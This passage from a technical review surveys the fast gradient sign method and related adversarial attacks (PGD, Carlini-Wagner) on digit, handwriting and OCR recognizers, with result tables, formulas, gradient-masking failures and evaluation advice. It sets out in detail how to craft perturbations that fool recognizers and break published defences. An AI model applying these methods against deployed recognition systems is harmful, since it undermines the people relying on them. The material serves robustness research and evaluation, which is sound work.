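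For the same reason, a successful FGSM attack is weak evidence about what causes adversarial examples. It shows that the loss rises far enough along one line, and all of these theories allow that. A failed attack is just as ambiguous, since the step may have been too short, clipping may have removed too much of it, or the loss may have curved away from its linear approximation. Five years after FGSM appeared, a review by Wiyatno and colleagues still described the cause as an open question.

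## Experiments on single characters with full access to the model

In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues ran the first experiments on the MNIST dataset to measure how often a single step causes an error. They used pixels on the 0-to-1 scale and ε = 0.25, computed the gradients on the model under attack, and counted how many test digits it then misclassified.

### The 2014 attacks on MNIST

| Model | Error on clean digits | Error after FGSM | Average confidence in mistakes |
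|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier | not given | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | about 1% | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Logistic regression, 3 against 7 | 1.6% | 99% | not given |
| RBF network | not given | 55.4% | 1.2% |
| MP-DBM (generative model) | 0.88% | 97.5% | not given |
| Average of twelve maxout networks | not given | 91.1% | not given |

The softmax classifier has no hidden layers, so each digit's score is a weighted sum of the pixels. After the attack, it got about one digit in a thousand right. The deep maxout network got more right, perhaps because FGSM assumes that the loss changes linearly with the pixels, and this network's loss departs from that. But its wrong answers came with much higher confidence, which is the probability a model assigns to its own answer. Someone who sends only low-confidence readings to a human checker would therefore miss most of these mistakes.

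With two classes, 3 and 7, guessing would give an error rate of 50%, so an error rate of 99% means that the attack reversed nearly every answer. Because one step is exact for logistic regression if clipping is ignored, no other attack with the same ε could have caused more errors. The other error rates are lower limits, since a better attack might cause errors that a single step misses.

Goodfellow and colleagues don't mention clipping pixel values to the valid range of 0 to 1. Without clipping, values could run from −0.25 to 1.25, and the error rates for valid images might be somewhat lower than those reported. They also don't report how these models handle digits with random changes of ±0.25, which would have separated the effect of the chosen direction from the effect of adding noise of that size.

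### What the controls were for

The RBF (radial basis function) network was a test of the claim that linearity causes confident mistakes. It responds strongly only near its stored centres, so if the claim is right, it shouldn't make such mistakes, and it didn't. Its average confidence was 1.2%, which is lower than a softmax over ten digits could produce, because softmax probabilities sum to 1 and at least one of the ten must be 10% or more. The RBF network gives each digit a separate probability, so all ten can be low.

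The RBF network's error rate of 55.4% is harder to interpret, because Goodfellow and colleagues don't give its error rate on clean digits and they describe RBF units as poor at generalizing. They also tried deeper RBF networks, but every one that was nonlinear enough to resist the attack fitted its training data badly.

The attack raised the error rate of the MP-DBM (multi-prediction deep Boltzmann machine) from 0.88% to 97.5%. The MP-DBM is a generative model, so it learns what digits look like as well as how to label them, and one might hope it would treat an attacked image as unlike any real digit. Many generative models need a separate classifier to label digits accurately, and that classifier could be at fault for any mistakes. The MP-DBM labels digits well without one, and gradients can pass through it. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that being generative isn't enough to resist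 the attack, and left open whether some other form of generative training would help.

The ensemble of twelve maxout networks tested whether adversarial examples exploit the quirks of a single network, which averaging should cancel out. The networks differed in their starting weights, the order of their training examples, and which units the training program randomly switched off. Averaging didn't help. The ensemble's error rate was 91.1%, compared with 89.4% for one network. Even when the attack used the gradient of only one member, the ensemble misclassified 87.9% of the digits.

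The twelve networks therefore shared most of their weaknesses, at least at this budget. They also had the same architecture and training set, and the budget was far above the 3/255 at which Crawford and colleagues found many examples specific to one network. An attack with a much smaller ε might have revealed more differences between them.

### Changing the size of the step

The results above all use the same ε. Goodfellow and colleagues also plotted the maxout network's scores for an image of a 4 at other values of ε, including negative ones, which subtract the perturbation instead of adding it. The network classified the image correctly only in a narrow range of ε around zero.

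A maxout network's scores have to be piecewise linear along any straight path, so the plot was bound to contain straight pieces, but it also shows that they were long enough to see. If the scores had changed direction every 0.01, say, the gradient at the original image would have predicted the scores at 0.25 poorly.

The long runs of wrong answers are evidence against the theory that adversarial examples lie in tiny, scattered pockets, since an attacker with the right direction doesn't need to find an exact ε.

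Far along the path, the image stops looking like a digit, yet the scores become more extreme. Goodfellow and colleagues found similar behaviour with images of random noise. They counted an error whenever a model gave any digit a probability above 0.5. The maxout network did so for 98.35% of 10,000 noise images, with an average confidence of 92.8%, while a softmax classifier did so for 59.8% and the RBF network never did. A high confidence score is therefore poor evidence that an image contains a character.

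### Whether people can still read the digits

An error rate of 99.9% would mean little if people couldn't read the digits either. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that people can, because an MNIST pixel only has to show whether there is ink. At ε = 0.25, the attack can lower ink from 1 to 0.75 and raise paper from 0 to 0.25, which leaves them 0.5 apart and keeps the strokes distinct. At ε = 0.5, an attacker could turn both the same grey and erase the digit. Goodfellow and colleagues report no experiment with human readers.

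The same ε would visibly degrade a photograph, where small differences in shade carry much of the information. Two neighbouring pixels of the same grey could end up half the full range apart, and the speckle would hide fine texture. An ε of 0.25 can also erase faint writing, such as pencil marks that differ from the paper by only 0.4, because the attacker can close a gap of up to 0.5. The legibility argument therefore applies to clean, high-contrast characters but not to every scan or street sign.

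### A recognizer that seemed to resist

The 2014 models are outdated, and later tests mostly use convolutional networks, but the basic result has held up. For example, *Feature Statistics with Uncertainty Help Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that FGSM at ε = 0.3 cut the accuracy of an undefended baseline network on MNIST from 99.20% to 13.59%.

Deelaka, Jayakody and Silva reported a very different result for GeoTRNet, a small text recognizer they presented in *Geometric Perception based Efficient Text Recognition* (2023). GeoTRNet scans a greyscale strip one column of pixels at a time, using LSTM layers, which carry information from column to column. It always outputs the same number of characters, so its task is closer to classifying several digits at once than to reading text of unknown length. They tested the attack on strips of eight MNIST digits. Accuracy fell from 96.55% on clean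 strips to 88.65% at ε = 0.3. At ε = 0.1 it fell by less than one point.

If this is real robustness, it is remarkable for a network with about 11,000 parameters and no adversarial training. It would also be hard to reconcile with the linear theory, since Goodfellow and colleagues had listed LSTMs among the networks that are too linear to resist adversarial perturbations. But Deelaka and colleagues ran only FGSM attacks. A one-step attack can fail because of gradient masking, where a model's gradients become uninformative even though adversarial examples still exist.

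Testing with FGSM alone can make a recognizer look more robust than it is. *Streaming Adversarial Robustness in Fuzzy ARTMAP* (Cairns, Brito da Silva and colleagues, 2026) attacks another unusual recognizer, which compares an image with thousands of stored categories and returns the label of the best match. On USPS, a set of small handwritten digits, its accuracy averaged over budgets from 0.05 to 0.35 was 72.0% against FGSM but 18.6% against PGD with 20 steps.

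Deelaka and colleagues also don't state the pixel scale for their attack on GeoTRNet, so the size of the attack is unclear. If pixels ran from 0 to 1, ε = 0.3 was a large perturbation. If they ran from 0 to 255, it was less than a third of one grey level, and losing 7.90 points to such a small change would be a sign of weakness.

Deelaka and colleagues also make an error when comparing their results with earlier work. They cite an error rate of 87.15% at ε = 0.1 as an MNIST result, but it comes from a different type of maxout network tested on CIFAR-10 photographs. Goodfellow and colleagues had rescaled those photographs to a standard deviation of about 0.5, so their 0.1 isn't on the 0-to-1 scale. The 2014 paper therefore has no MNIST figure to compare with GeoTRNet's small loss at ε = 0.1. The comparison at higher budgets is fairer if the pixel scales match, because the 89.4% error rate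 at ε = 0.25 is from MNIST.

Deelaka and colleagues take the result as support for restricting the input to greyscale. But greyscale input can't explain the difference from the 2014 networks, because those also used greyscale images, from MNIST.

Even at face value, the drop in accuracy from 96.55% to 88.65% may matter more than it appears. If these figures refer to single digits and mistakes are independent, the chance of reading all eight digits of a strip correctly falls from 0.9655⁸, or about 75%, to 0.8865⁸, or about 38%. For meter readings or account numbers, where every digit has to be right, the attack would spoil about half of the strips that were previously read correctly.

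The robustness of GeoTRNet therefore remains unproven. A many-step attack with a stated pixel scale would be a much better test, if it could use the whole budget. *Evasion Attacks* (2026), which uses FGSM as a baseline on MNIST, runs PGD for 20 steps of 0.01, so the steps can move a pixel by at most 0.20 from its starting value. At that experiment's largest budget, 0.30, FGSM can therefore move pixels further than PGD, unless PGD starts from a randomly shifted image.

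### Letters and other scripts

Cairns and colleagues tested the same kind of model on EMNIST letters, which have 26 classes to confuse instead of the 10 in MNIST. It read 80.8% of clean letters correctly. After a 20-step PGD attack at ε = 0.30, it could still read only 12.2% of the letters it had previously read correctly, compared with 31.7% on MNIST under the same attack and with images of the same size. The researchers give no FGSM result for letters.

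The model picks the best-matching category, and that choice has no useful gradient, so Cairns and colleagues replaced it with a smooth approximation. A setting called the temperature controls how closely the approximation follows the real choice. On USPS digits at ε = 0.20, PGD succeeded against 54.1% of the images with a loose approximation and 93.8% with a close one. An attack can therefore be weak even with full access to the model if the attacker chooses a poor approximation.

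Tamura, Iwana and Lee (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Online Handwriting using Salience-based Temporal Editing*, ran FGSM on letters and Chinese characters with full access to a convolutional network. Their inputs are recordings of pen movements, such as those from a tablet, rather than images. Each character is a sequence of points whose horizontal and vertical coordinates lie between −1 and 1, and ε limits the change to each coordinate. The digits and letters come from Unipen and have 50 points per character. The Chinese characters come from CASIA-OLHWDB, which has 3,755 classes and more than 224,000 test samples.

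| Characters | ε (scale −1 to 1) | Clean accuracy | After FGSM | After PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.1 | 98.9% | 73.8% | 12.4% |
| Uppercase letters | 0.1 | 98.1% | 68.7% | 13.7% |
| Lowercase letters | 0.1 | 97.1% | 64.5% | 30.4% |
| Chinese characters | 0.03 | 95.0% | 65.2% | 53.8% |

FGSM caused errors in every set, but far fewer than on MNIST. The coordinates have a range of 2, so an ε of 0.1 is only 5% of the range, compared with 25% in the 2014 experiments. The smaller ε doesn't fully explain the difference, because PGD reduced accuracy on digits to 12.4% with the same ε. Adversarial examples therefore existed for most of the digits that FGSM failed to change. For these networks, the gradient at the starting point seems to be a poor guide to the best change within ε.

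The gap is much smaller for Chinese, where the budget was less than a third as large and even PGD left accuracy at 53.8%. The Carlini-Wagner attack reduced accuracy to 0.71%, but it limits the total ℓ2 change instead of the change to each coordinate, so it could move a few points much further than FGSM or PGD. These results don't show whether Chinese characters are easier or harder to attack than Latin letters, because Tamura and colleagues changed the budget along with the script.

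FGSM also affects legibility differently when the input is pen movements. It usually shifts each point by ε horizontally and ε vertically, and neighbouring points may move in opposite directions, which makes a smooth stroke jagged. When Tamura and colleagues drew the attacked characters as images, the jitter was clearly visible, and they consider it easy to detect. People may still be able to read the shaky characters, but Tamura and colleagues left tests with human readers to future work.

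The results for pen movements can't replace results on scanned characters, because scanned characters have many more inputs and clipping removes part of the attack. Other recent work covers images of non-Latin characters, but with different attacks or less access to the model. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) uses PGD on KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters in the MNIST format. *Threats to Arabic Handwriting Recognition* (2026) includes FGSM, but only as a transfer attack.

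## Experiments comparing one step with many steps

On both USPS digits and pen strokes, attacks that took many steps caused far more errors than FGSM with the same budget. FGSM is still the standard baseline because it needs only one backward pass and has no setting except ε, so two laboratories that attack the same network with the same ε should get the same result. But FGSM is a weak test, because it relies on a single gradient computed at the original image, and its step may end far from that image.

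### Overshooting

Suppose an image has one pixel, and changing it by δ changes the loss by

$$L(\delta) = \delta - 2\delta^2$$

At the original image the slope is 1, so FGSM raises the pixel by the whole budget, ε. With ε = 0.5, the loss increases by 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, while a change of 0.25 would have increased it by 0.125, the most possible. With ε = 0.6, FGSM would lower the loss by 0.12.

Smaller steps avoid most of this. If the attacker moves the pixel by 0.1 at a time and recomputes the slope after each move, the pixel goes to 0.1, then 0.2, then 0.3. The slope is negative at 0.3, so the next step goes back to 0.2, and the pixel then alternates between these two values. Both give a gain of 0.12.

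A fix that needs less computation is to keep the FGSM direction and try several step lengths, which takes one gradient in total and one forward pass per length. Trying several lengths is enough for a single pixel. With more pixels, the direction may be wrong, as in the earlier two-pixel example, and then no length gives the best result.

### The iterative attacks and their cost

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, introduced the basic iterative method, which repeats a small FGSM step:

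$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{k+1} = \text{clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big(x_k + \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x_k, y))\big)$$

The clipping keeps each pixel within ε of its original value and inside the valid range. The experiments used a step size α of 1 on the 0-to-255 scale and took the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε steps, which is 20 steps for ε = 16. This rule was a heuristic meant to let pixels reach the ε limit while keeping the amount of computation manageable.

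Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form used by Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, has the same update rule, because returning to a max-norm budget just means clipping each pixel. The difference is the starting point:

$$x_0 = x + u, \qquad u_i \text{ drawn at random from } [-\varepsilon, \varepsilon]$$

The attacker can restart from other random points and keep whichever result does the most damage.

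The Carlini-Wagner attack looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen label $t$, with no fixed budget. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* gives the ℓ2 version as

$$\min_w\ \lVert x' - x \rVert_2^2 + c \cdot f(x'), \qquad x' = \tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh w + 1)$$

$$f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z_i(x') - Z_t(x'),\ -\kappa\Big)$$

Here $Z_i$ is the score for label $i$ before the softmax. $f$ is positive as long as another label scores higher than $t$. With κ = 0, it reaches its minimum when $t$ ties for the highest score, and with a larger κ, reaching the minimum requires a more confident mistake. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, every $x'$ is a valid image and needs no clipping. The attacker searches for a good value of $c$, much as Szegedy's group did. A max-norm version replaces the squared distance with a penalty on pixels that change by more than a threshold,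 and lowers the threshold by a tenth each time all the changes are below it.

Carlini and Wagner compared seven candidates for $f$ and found that cross-entropy, the usual choice until then, was among the worst. Its gradient is tiny near the original image and grows enormously on the way to the adversarial one, so no single $c$ works for the whole search. FGSM and PGD avoid this problem because they discard the gradient's size.

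Each step of any of these attacks takes one forward and one backward pass:

| Attack | Settings | Forward-backward pairs per image |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | any ε | 1 |
| Basic iterative method | ε = 16 (0–255 scale) | 20 |
| PGD | 40 steps, one start | 40 |
| PGD | 100 steps, 20 starts | 2,000 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 20 values of $c$, 10,000 steps each | 200,000 |

Checking whether a finished image fools the network takes one more forward pass. On the 10,000 MNIST test digits, FGSM needs 10,000 pairs of forward and backward passes, and the Carlini-Wagner attack needs two billion. Most of the two billion are a precaution, because the optimizer usually gets within 5% of its final result in the first 1,000 steps. Carlini and Wagner report that no attack took more than a few minutes per image, so the extra computation inconveniences researchers but would hardly stop an attacker.

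### Accuracy under FGSM is only an upper bound

A network is robust on an image, for a given ε, if it gives the right answer after every allowed change. FGSM tries one of those changes. Over $N$ test images, therefore,

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\ \min_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_j + \delta) = y_j\big]\ \le\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_j + \delta_j^{\text{FGSM}}) = y_j\big]$$

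where $f$ is now the network's answer and $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The left side is the accuracy under the worst perturbation, and the right side is the accuracy under FGSM.

Low accuracy under FGSM shows that a network is not robust, because every error is a working adversarial example. High accuracy may mean that the network is robust or that the single step failed to find adversarial examples that exist. Accuracy under FGSM or PGD is therefore only an upper bound on accuracy against the worst allowed changes, though PGD usually gives a tighter one. A lower bound requires a mathematical proof that no allowed change causes an error, which is much harder to obtain.

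### One step and many steps on photographs

Kurakin and his co-authors ran their first comparison on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They attacked a standard network, Inception v3, on all 50,000 validation images. Even at ε = 2 on the 0-to-255 scale, FGSM cut the network's accuracy by half. Accuracy stayed about the same up to ε = 32, then slowly fell to almost zero at ε = 128, where people couldn't recognize the images either. For every ε below 48, the basic iterative method lowered accuracy more than FGSM did, with a much finer perturbation.

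A second paper by Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), gives error rates for four Inception networks on 1,000 photographs at ε = 16. Depending on the network, FGSM caused errors on 62% to 70% of the photographs, and the basic iterative method caused errors on 73% to 79%. Inception v3 gets about 22% wrong without any attack. An iterative attack aimed at the label to which the network assigned the lowest probability raised the error rate to 99% or 100%.

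The third result also shows that the second understates how vulnerable the networks were. They still classified more than a fifth of the photographs correctly after 20 untargeted steps, but almost none after a targeted attack with the same budget and number of steps.

Targeted attacks also expose the weakness of a single step most clearly. Carlini and Wagner searched for the smallest ε at which FGSM and its iterative version produced a required label, and compared them with their own max-norm attack. They used 1,000 images from each collection:

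| Images and goal | FGSM | Iterative version | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, random wrong label | 42% (0.26) | 100% (0.19) | 100% (0.16) |
| CIFAR-10, random wrong label | 51% (0.029) | 100% (0.014) | 100% (0.013) |
| ImageNet, random wrong label | 2% (0.064) | 99% (0.01) | 100% (0.006) |
| ImageNet, any wrong label | 100% (0.004) | 100% (0.004) | 100% (0.004) |

The percentages are success rates, and the numbers in brackets are the average max-norm change on the 0-to-1 scale. The averages exclude failed attacks, which makes FGSM look better than it is. For the hardest target label on each MNIST digit, FGSM never succeeded at any ε, while the other two attacks always did.

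Most of the Carlini-Wagner attack's advantage comes from taking many steps rather than from its more elaborate objective. On CIFAR-10, the plain iterative method had to change images hardly more than the Carlini-Wagner attack did. For the easiest target labels it changed them slightly less, 0.008 against 0.009, although the paper claims that its attack always finds the closest adversarial examples.

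The last row differs from the results of Kurakin and his colleagues because Carlini and Wagner stopped at the first ε that worked, while a fixed ε forces FGSM to take the full step. In Carlini and Wagner's test, FGSM fooled Inception v3 on every photograph with an average change of about 1/255, whereas in the test by Kurakin and his colleagues it left about a third of the answers correct at ε = 16. A budget of 16/255 also allows a change of 1/255, so most of the photographs that FGSM left correct at ε = 16 were probably not robust, and the full step had gone past a smaller change that would have caused an error.

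### Networks trained to resist PGD

For an ordinary network, FGSM is often damning enough. Mądry and colleagues trained a convolutional network on MNIST that got 99.2% of clean digits right and 6.4% after FGSM at ε = 0.3. More steps would add little to that verdict. They matter more for networks with some real robustness, such as the ones that the group trained on PGD examples:

| Attack | MNIST accuracy, ε = 0.3 (0–1 scale) | CIFAR-10 accuracy, ε = 8 (0–255 scale) |
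|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | not given | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | not given | 45.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 93.2% | not given |
| PGD, 100 steps | 91.8% | not given |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 starts | 89.3% | not given |

On MNIST, the error rate was 4.4% under FGSM and 10.7% under the strongest attack. Testing only with FGSM would have missed more than half of the errors. The gain from 40 to 100 steps may be partly because 40 steps are sometimes too few to move a pixel across its allowed range. After a random start, a pixel can be up to 0.6 away from the far edge of that range, and 40 steps of 0.01 cover only 0.4.

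These figures might still be too high, so Mądry and colleagues checked whether PGD was missing points with a higher loss. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images. The runs ended at many different places, but with very similar losses and no extreme outliers. They conjecture that no attack based only on gradients will do much better, though they can't rule out isolated points with a far higher loss. Some of the perturbations pointed against the gradient at the original image, so FGSM could not have found them. They note that when ε is small, the loss is often close enough to linear for FGSM to find nearly the same examples as PGD.

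### Gradient masking

Overshooting can happen in any network, but gradient masking can make one-step attacks far weaker than iterative ones. Kurakin and colleagues trained an Inception v3 network partly on one-step examples aimed at the least likely label. At ε = 16, it classified 73.9% of such examples correctly, close to its 77.6% accuracy on clean images, while an ordinary network classified 29.5% correctly. The iterative version of the same attack reduced the trained network's accuracy to 1.5%, barely above the ordinary network's 0.7%.

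Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, explain how this comes about:

1. Training adjusts the weights so that the loss is low at the point where the one-step attack lands.
2. The same weights determine the gradient, and so also determine where the attack lands.
3. Training can therefore succeed by making the loss low everywhere within the budget, or by bending the loss near each image so that the gradient leads to a harmless spot.
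4. If the loss bends in this way, one-step attacks fail, although images with a high loss still exist elsewhere within the budget.

(When robustness to many-step attacks collapses suddenly during one-step training, researchers call it catastrophic overfitting.)

Tramèr and colleagues checked this on the network that Kurakin's team had trained. The loss after one step was 19% of the loss after an iterative attack for an ordinary Inception v3, and 7% for the adversarially trained one. The cosine similarity between the one-step and iterative perturbations was also lower in the adversarially trained network, at 0.02 instead of 0.13 (1 would mean the same direction). Its gradient was misleading but had not faded, since its average length was 0.17, against 0.10 in the ordinary network.

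If the bend is confined to the neighbourhood of the original image, the random first step described earlier takes the attacker out of it. With a random step of size α, the attack is

$$x' = x + \alpha\,\text{sign}(r), \qquad x^{\text{adv}} = x' + (\varepsilon - \alpha)\,\text{sign}(\nabla_{x'} J(\theta, x', y))$$

where each entry of $r$ is random noise. The attack still needs only one gradient. They set α to ε/2, so the two steps either add up to ε or cancel out. If the random signs are unrelated to the gradient's, about half of the pixels end up where they began.

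Even so, the random step made the attack stronger. Tramèr and colleagues tested a version aimed at the least likely label on 10,000 ImageNet photographs, with ε = 16/256. On the adversarially trained Inception v3, the error rate was 26.6% after the plain single step, slightly above the 22.0% on clean photographs. With the random step first, it was 64.8%. An iterative attack with two gradient steps produced an error rate of 58.3%, so a random first step was more useful than one along the network's own gradient. The random step had a smaller effect on ordinary networks, raising the error rate of the ordinary Inception v3 from 69.6% to 80.0%.

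However, the random step does not replace many steps. An MNIST network that the group trained on examples made with the random step classified over 90% of such examples correctly, but only 18.0% of those made with 20 steps of PGD.

### Gradients that round to zero

Masking can also come from arithmetic. Defensive distillation, an early defence, trains a network with its scores divided by a large number $T$ before the softmax, then removes the division when the network is used. The network compensates by learning scores about $T$ times larger. With $T$ = 100, Carlini and Wagner measured an average total score size of 482, compared with 5.8 without distillation.

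If one label's logit leads another's by 5, the other label's probability is at most roughly $e^{-5}$, or 0.7%. With a lead of 500, it is about $10^{-217}$, which a 32-bit number can only store as zero. The gradient and its sign then become exactly zero too, so FGSM returns the original image and the network looks perfectly robust even if it isn't.

Dividing the scores by $T$ again before computing the gradient fixed the older L-BFGS attack, but FGSM still failed, and Carlini and Wagner say they can't explain why. Their own attack uses the raw scores and succeeded on every image. On MNIST, distillation only raised the average change their attack needed from 0.16 to 0.18.

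### Defences that relied on masking

By 2018, researchers commonly tested new defences with iterative attacks, and several defences appeared to withstand them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from papers accepted that year by ICLR, a machine-learning conference. All nine were claimed to be robust to white-box attacks, but none had a proof. Seven relied on masked gradients. The team broke six of these completely and one partially, while staying within the attack limits that each defence claimed to withstand.

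One of the seven, thermometer encoding, was a direct response to the theory that linearity causes adversarial examples. It replaces each pixel with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The encoding jumps from one level to the next and so has no useful gradient. Combined with adversarial training, it reportedly kept 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031 on the 0-to-1 scale. Athalye and colleagues attacked it using the real encoding in the forward pass and a smooth approximation in the backward pass. Accuracy fell to 30%, below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieves without the encoding.

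Another defence, stochastic activation pruning, randomly switches off parts of the network each time it runs. Its designers had tested it only with a single gradient step. A gradient computed on one run reflects that run's random draw, and the next run uses a different draw. An iterative attack that averaged the gradient over ten draws at each step reduced accuracy to 0% at ε = 0.031.

The two defences that didn't rely on masking both used adversarial training. One was the PGD training of Mądry's group, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce its robustness below what the group had claimed.

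### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list results that suggest masked gradients, such as FGSM beating PGD. An attack with many steps can reach any point that a single step can, so if it does worse, it has probably got stuck, though its steps may also add up to less than ε. Black-box attacks that beat white-box ones are also suspicious, because the white-box attacker has strictly more information. With thermometer encoding, examples transferred from another network reduced accuracy to 67%, while the designers' own white-box attack had left it at 80%. It is also a bad sign if random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.

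Success should also rise with ε, because a larger budget includes every change that a smaller one allows. This check is reliable only for attacks that can use less than the full budget. FGSM always uses all of it, and a longer step isn't always more effective, so its success on the ordinary Inception v3 hardly changed between ε = 2 and ε = 32.

With no limit on the change, any attack should succeed on every image. For greyscale characters, this can be checked at a specific limit. At ε = 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale, an attacker can turn every image the same grey, so the network must give the same answer to all of them. With ten equally common digits, it will be right 10% of the time. Mądry and colleagues point to an earlier paper by Uri Shaham and colleagues that reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7. That paper tested only with FGSM, and no network could really be that robust. The same check would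 be a quick first test for GeoTRNet, the small text recognizer that seemed to resist FGSM.

### Evaluation practice in 2025 and 2026

Recent work still reports FGSM, but seldom as the only evidence of robustness. Lin (2025), in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, studies networks trained on one-step examples, measures their robustness with PGD, and also reports AutoAttack results. One test includes both FGSM and PGD to show how much their results can differ. In character recognition, Cairns et al. (2026) and Tamura et al. (2026) also report FGSM together with stronger attacks.

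Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein released AutoAttack in 2020. It runs a fixed set of four attacks and counts an image as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under all four. One of the attacks is a random search that uses no gradients, so gradient masking alone can't stop it. Combining results image by image also gives a tighter bound on worst-case accuracy than using the best single attack. If FGSM fools 60 images out of 100, PGD fools 70, and at least one of the two fools 75, the worst-case accuracy is at most 25%, while PGD alone would give a bound of 30%.

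A fixed set of attacks can still miss a weakness specific to one defence. Athalye and colleagues therefore call for adaptive attacks, which an evaluator designs after the defence is final and with full knowledge of how it works. Examples include replacing thermometer encoding with a smooth version and using a smooth approximation, as Cairns and colleagues did on their recognizer.

Shared code also helps, because a weak implementation of an attack can make a network look robust. Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2018), in *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, give this as a reason for their library, and ask users to report its version and every attack setting. But their example sentence for reporting a result gives only an accuracy of 97.9% under FGSM at ε = 0.3, and omits the pixel scale. Without results from a stronger attack, that accuracy is weak evidence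 of robustness.

Their report also omits the sign function from the FGSM formula, printing it as $x + \varepsilon \nabla_x J$. Given the method's name, this is presumably a mistake, but anyone who copied the formula would get a different and often much weaker attack. In the four-pixel example, with ε = 0.2, the printed formula lowers the score from 0.6 to 0.07, which leaves the answer correct, whereas FGSM lowers it to −0.4. When a network gives its answer a probability close to 1, the gradient is close to zero and the image would hardly change.

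### What one step is still good for

FGSM is a sensible first check. If it makes a recognizer fail, as it did the ordinary MNIST networks, an attack with 2,000 passes per image isn't needed to show that the recognizer isn't robust. If it has no effect, the cause may be a zero gradient or a mistake in the code, and an evaluator can find that out in seconds. Any stronger attack should produce a higher error rate than FGSM does. FGSM is also useful for teaching, because a student can work through the whole attack by hand.

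FGSM's low computational demand matters most in training. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) notes that computation grows with the number of attack steps, since each step requires a full round of backpropagation. If every training image is attacked, FGSM roughly doubles the computation of ordinary training, while seven-step PGD multiplies it by eight. That project used 53 machines in parallel to train on PGD examples at the scale of ImageNet.

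A single step can even have an advantage when the attack is used in the physical world. Wiyatno and colleagues report that in tests with printed and photographed images, FGSM examples held up better than those from iterative attacks.

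## Experiments on words and lines of text

FGSM attacks a digit classifier by raising the loss for a single label. A recognizer that reads a word or a line returns a string, so the attacker needs a loss that covers the whole string, but the attack is otherwise the same. Most white-box studies of text recognition use many steps instead of one, and the most complete results for FGSM come from a single study of TrOCR.

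### Computing the step for a string

For a CTC recognizer such as CRNN, the attacker computes the CTC loss for the correct text and carries its gradient back to the pixels. If $a^t_k$ is the score of symbol $k$ in column $t$ before the softmax, the gradient with respect to that score is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial a^t_k} = y^t_k - P(\pi_t = k \mid \mathbf{l}, x)$$

The first term is the probability that the network gives to symbol $k$ in column $t$. The second is the share of the correct text's total probability that comes from alignments with $k$ in that column.

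In the earlier example, two columns each have probability 0.6 for "a" and 0.4 for the blank. The alignments with an "a" in the first column, "aa" and "a-", contribute 0.60 of the total probability of 0.84, a share of 0.71. The gradient is therefore 0.60 − 0.71 = −0.11 for "a" and +0.11 for the blank. The attacker looks for pixel changes that make "a" less likely and the blank more likely in both columns.

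Suppose the step swaps the two probabilities, so that each column now has 0.4 for "a" and 0.6 for the blank. A program that takes the most likely symbol in each column will return an empty string. Yet the loss has risen only from 0.17 to 0.45. The text "a" still has a total probability of 0.64, so a decoder that adds up alignments would still return it. Tesseract, a widely used open-source OCR program, has a decoder of this kind. It uses beam search, which keeps several likely alignments as it goes. One decoder can therefore misread a perturbed image that another reads correctly, even if both use the same network.

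For a decoder that writes one token at a time, the loss is the sum of the tokens' cross-entropies:

$$J = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The attacker must choose which earlier tokens to feed in. Beerens and Higham ran TrOCR on the clean image until it produced its end token, and used that output as the labels. The gradient then measures how each token's probability would change with the preceding tokens held fixed. As with the older attention decoders, it does not account for how one mistake can lead to others.

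In a targeted attack, the attacker can instead feed the decoder the chosen text as context. If the attack succeeds, this is exactly the context the decoder would use on its own, because each chosen token gets the highest score, so the decoder outputs it and uses it as context for the next.

The gradient also has to pass through the preprocessing, which usually includes resizing. If φ is the preprocessing function, the chain rule gives

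$$\nabla_x J = \left(\frac{\partial \phi}{\partial x}\right)^{\top} \nabla_{\phi(x)} J$$

An attacker who backpropagates only as far as the resized image φ(x) gets a perturbation for that image, not for the file that the recognizer will open. Suppose resizing halves the width by averaging pairs of pixels. Backpropagating through the resizing step gives both pixels in a pair the same sign, so FGSM moves them together and their average changes by the full ε. If resizing instead doubles the width by repeating each pixel, the gradients of the two copies are added to get the gradient of the original. Gradients of +3 and −1 add to +2, so FGSM raises the original pixel and both copies with it, although lowering the second copy would have raised the loss. To perturb the original file, Beerens and Higham had to write a preprocessor that supports backpropagation.

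Rounding to whole grey levels is another obstacle, because its gradient is zero almost everywhere. FGSM can avoid rounding by using a whole-number ε on the 0-to-255 scale, since adding the perturbation to an 8-bit image then gives another 8-bit image.

### The claim that FGSM can't be used on text

In *What Machines See Is Not What They Get* (2020), Xu, Chen and colleagues wrote that attacks such as FGSM and Carlini-Wagner "cannot be used" on scene text recognizers because these models have diverse and complex loss functions. In 2023, Beerens and Higham applied both attacks to TrOCR and called the FGSM version straightforward.

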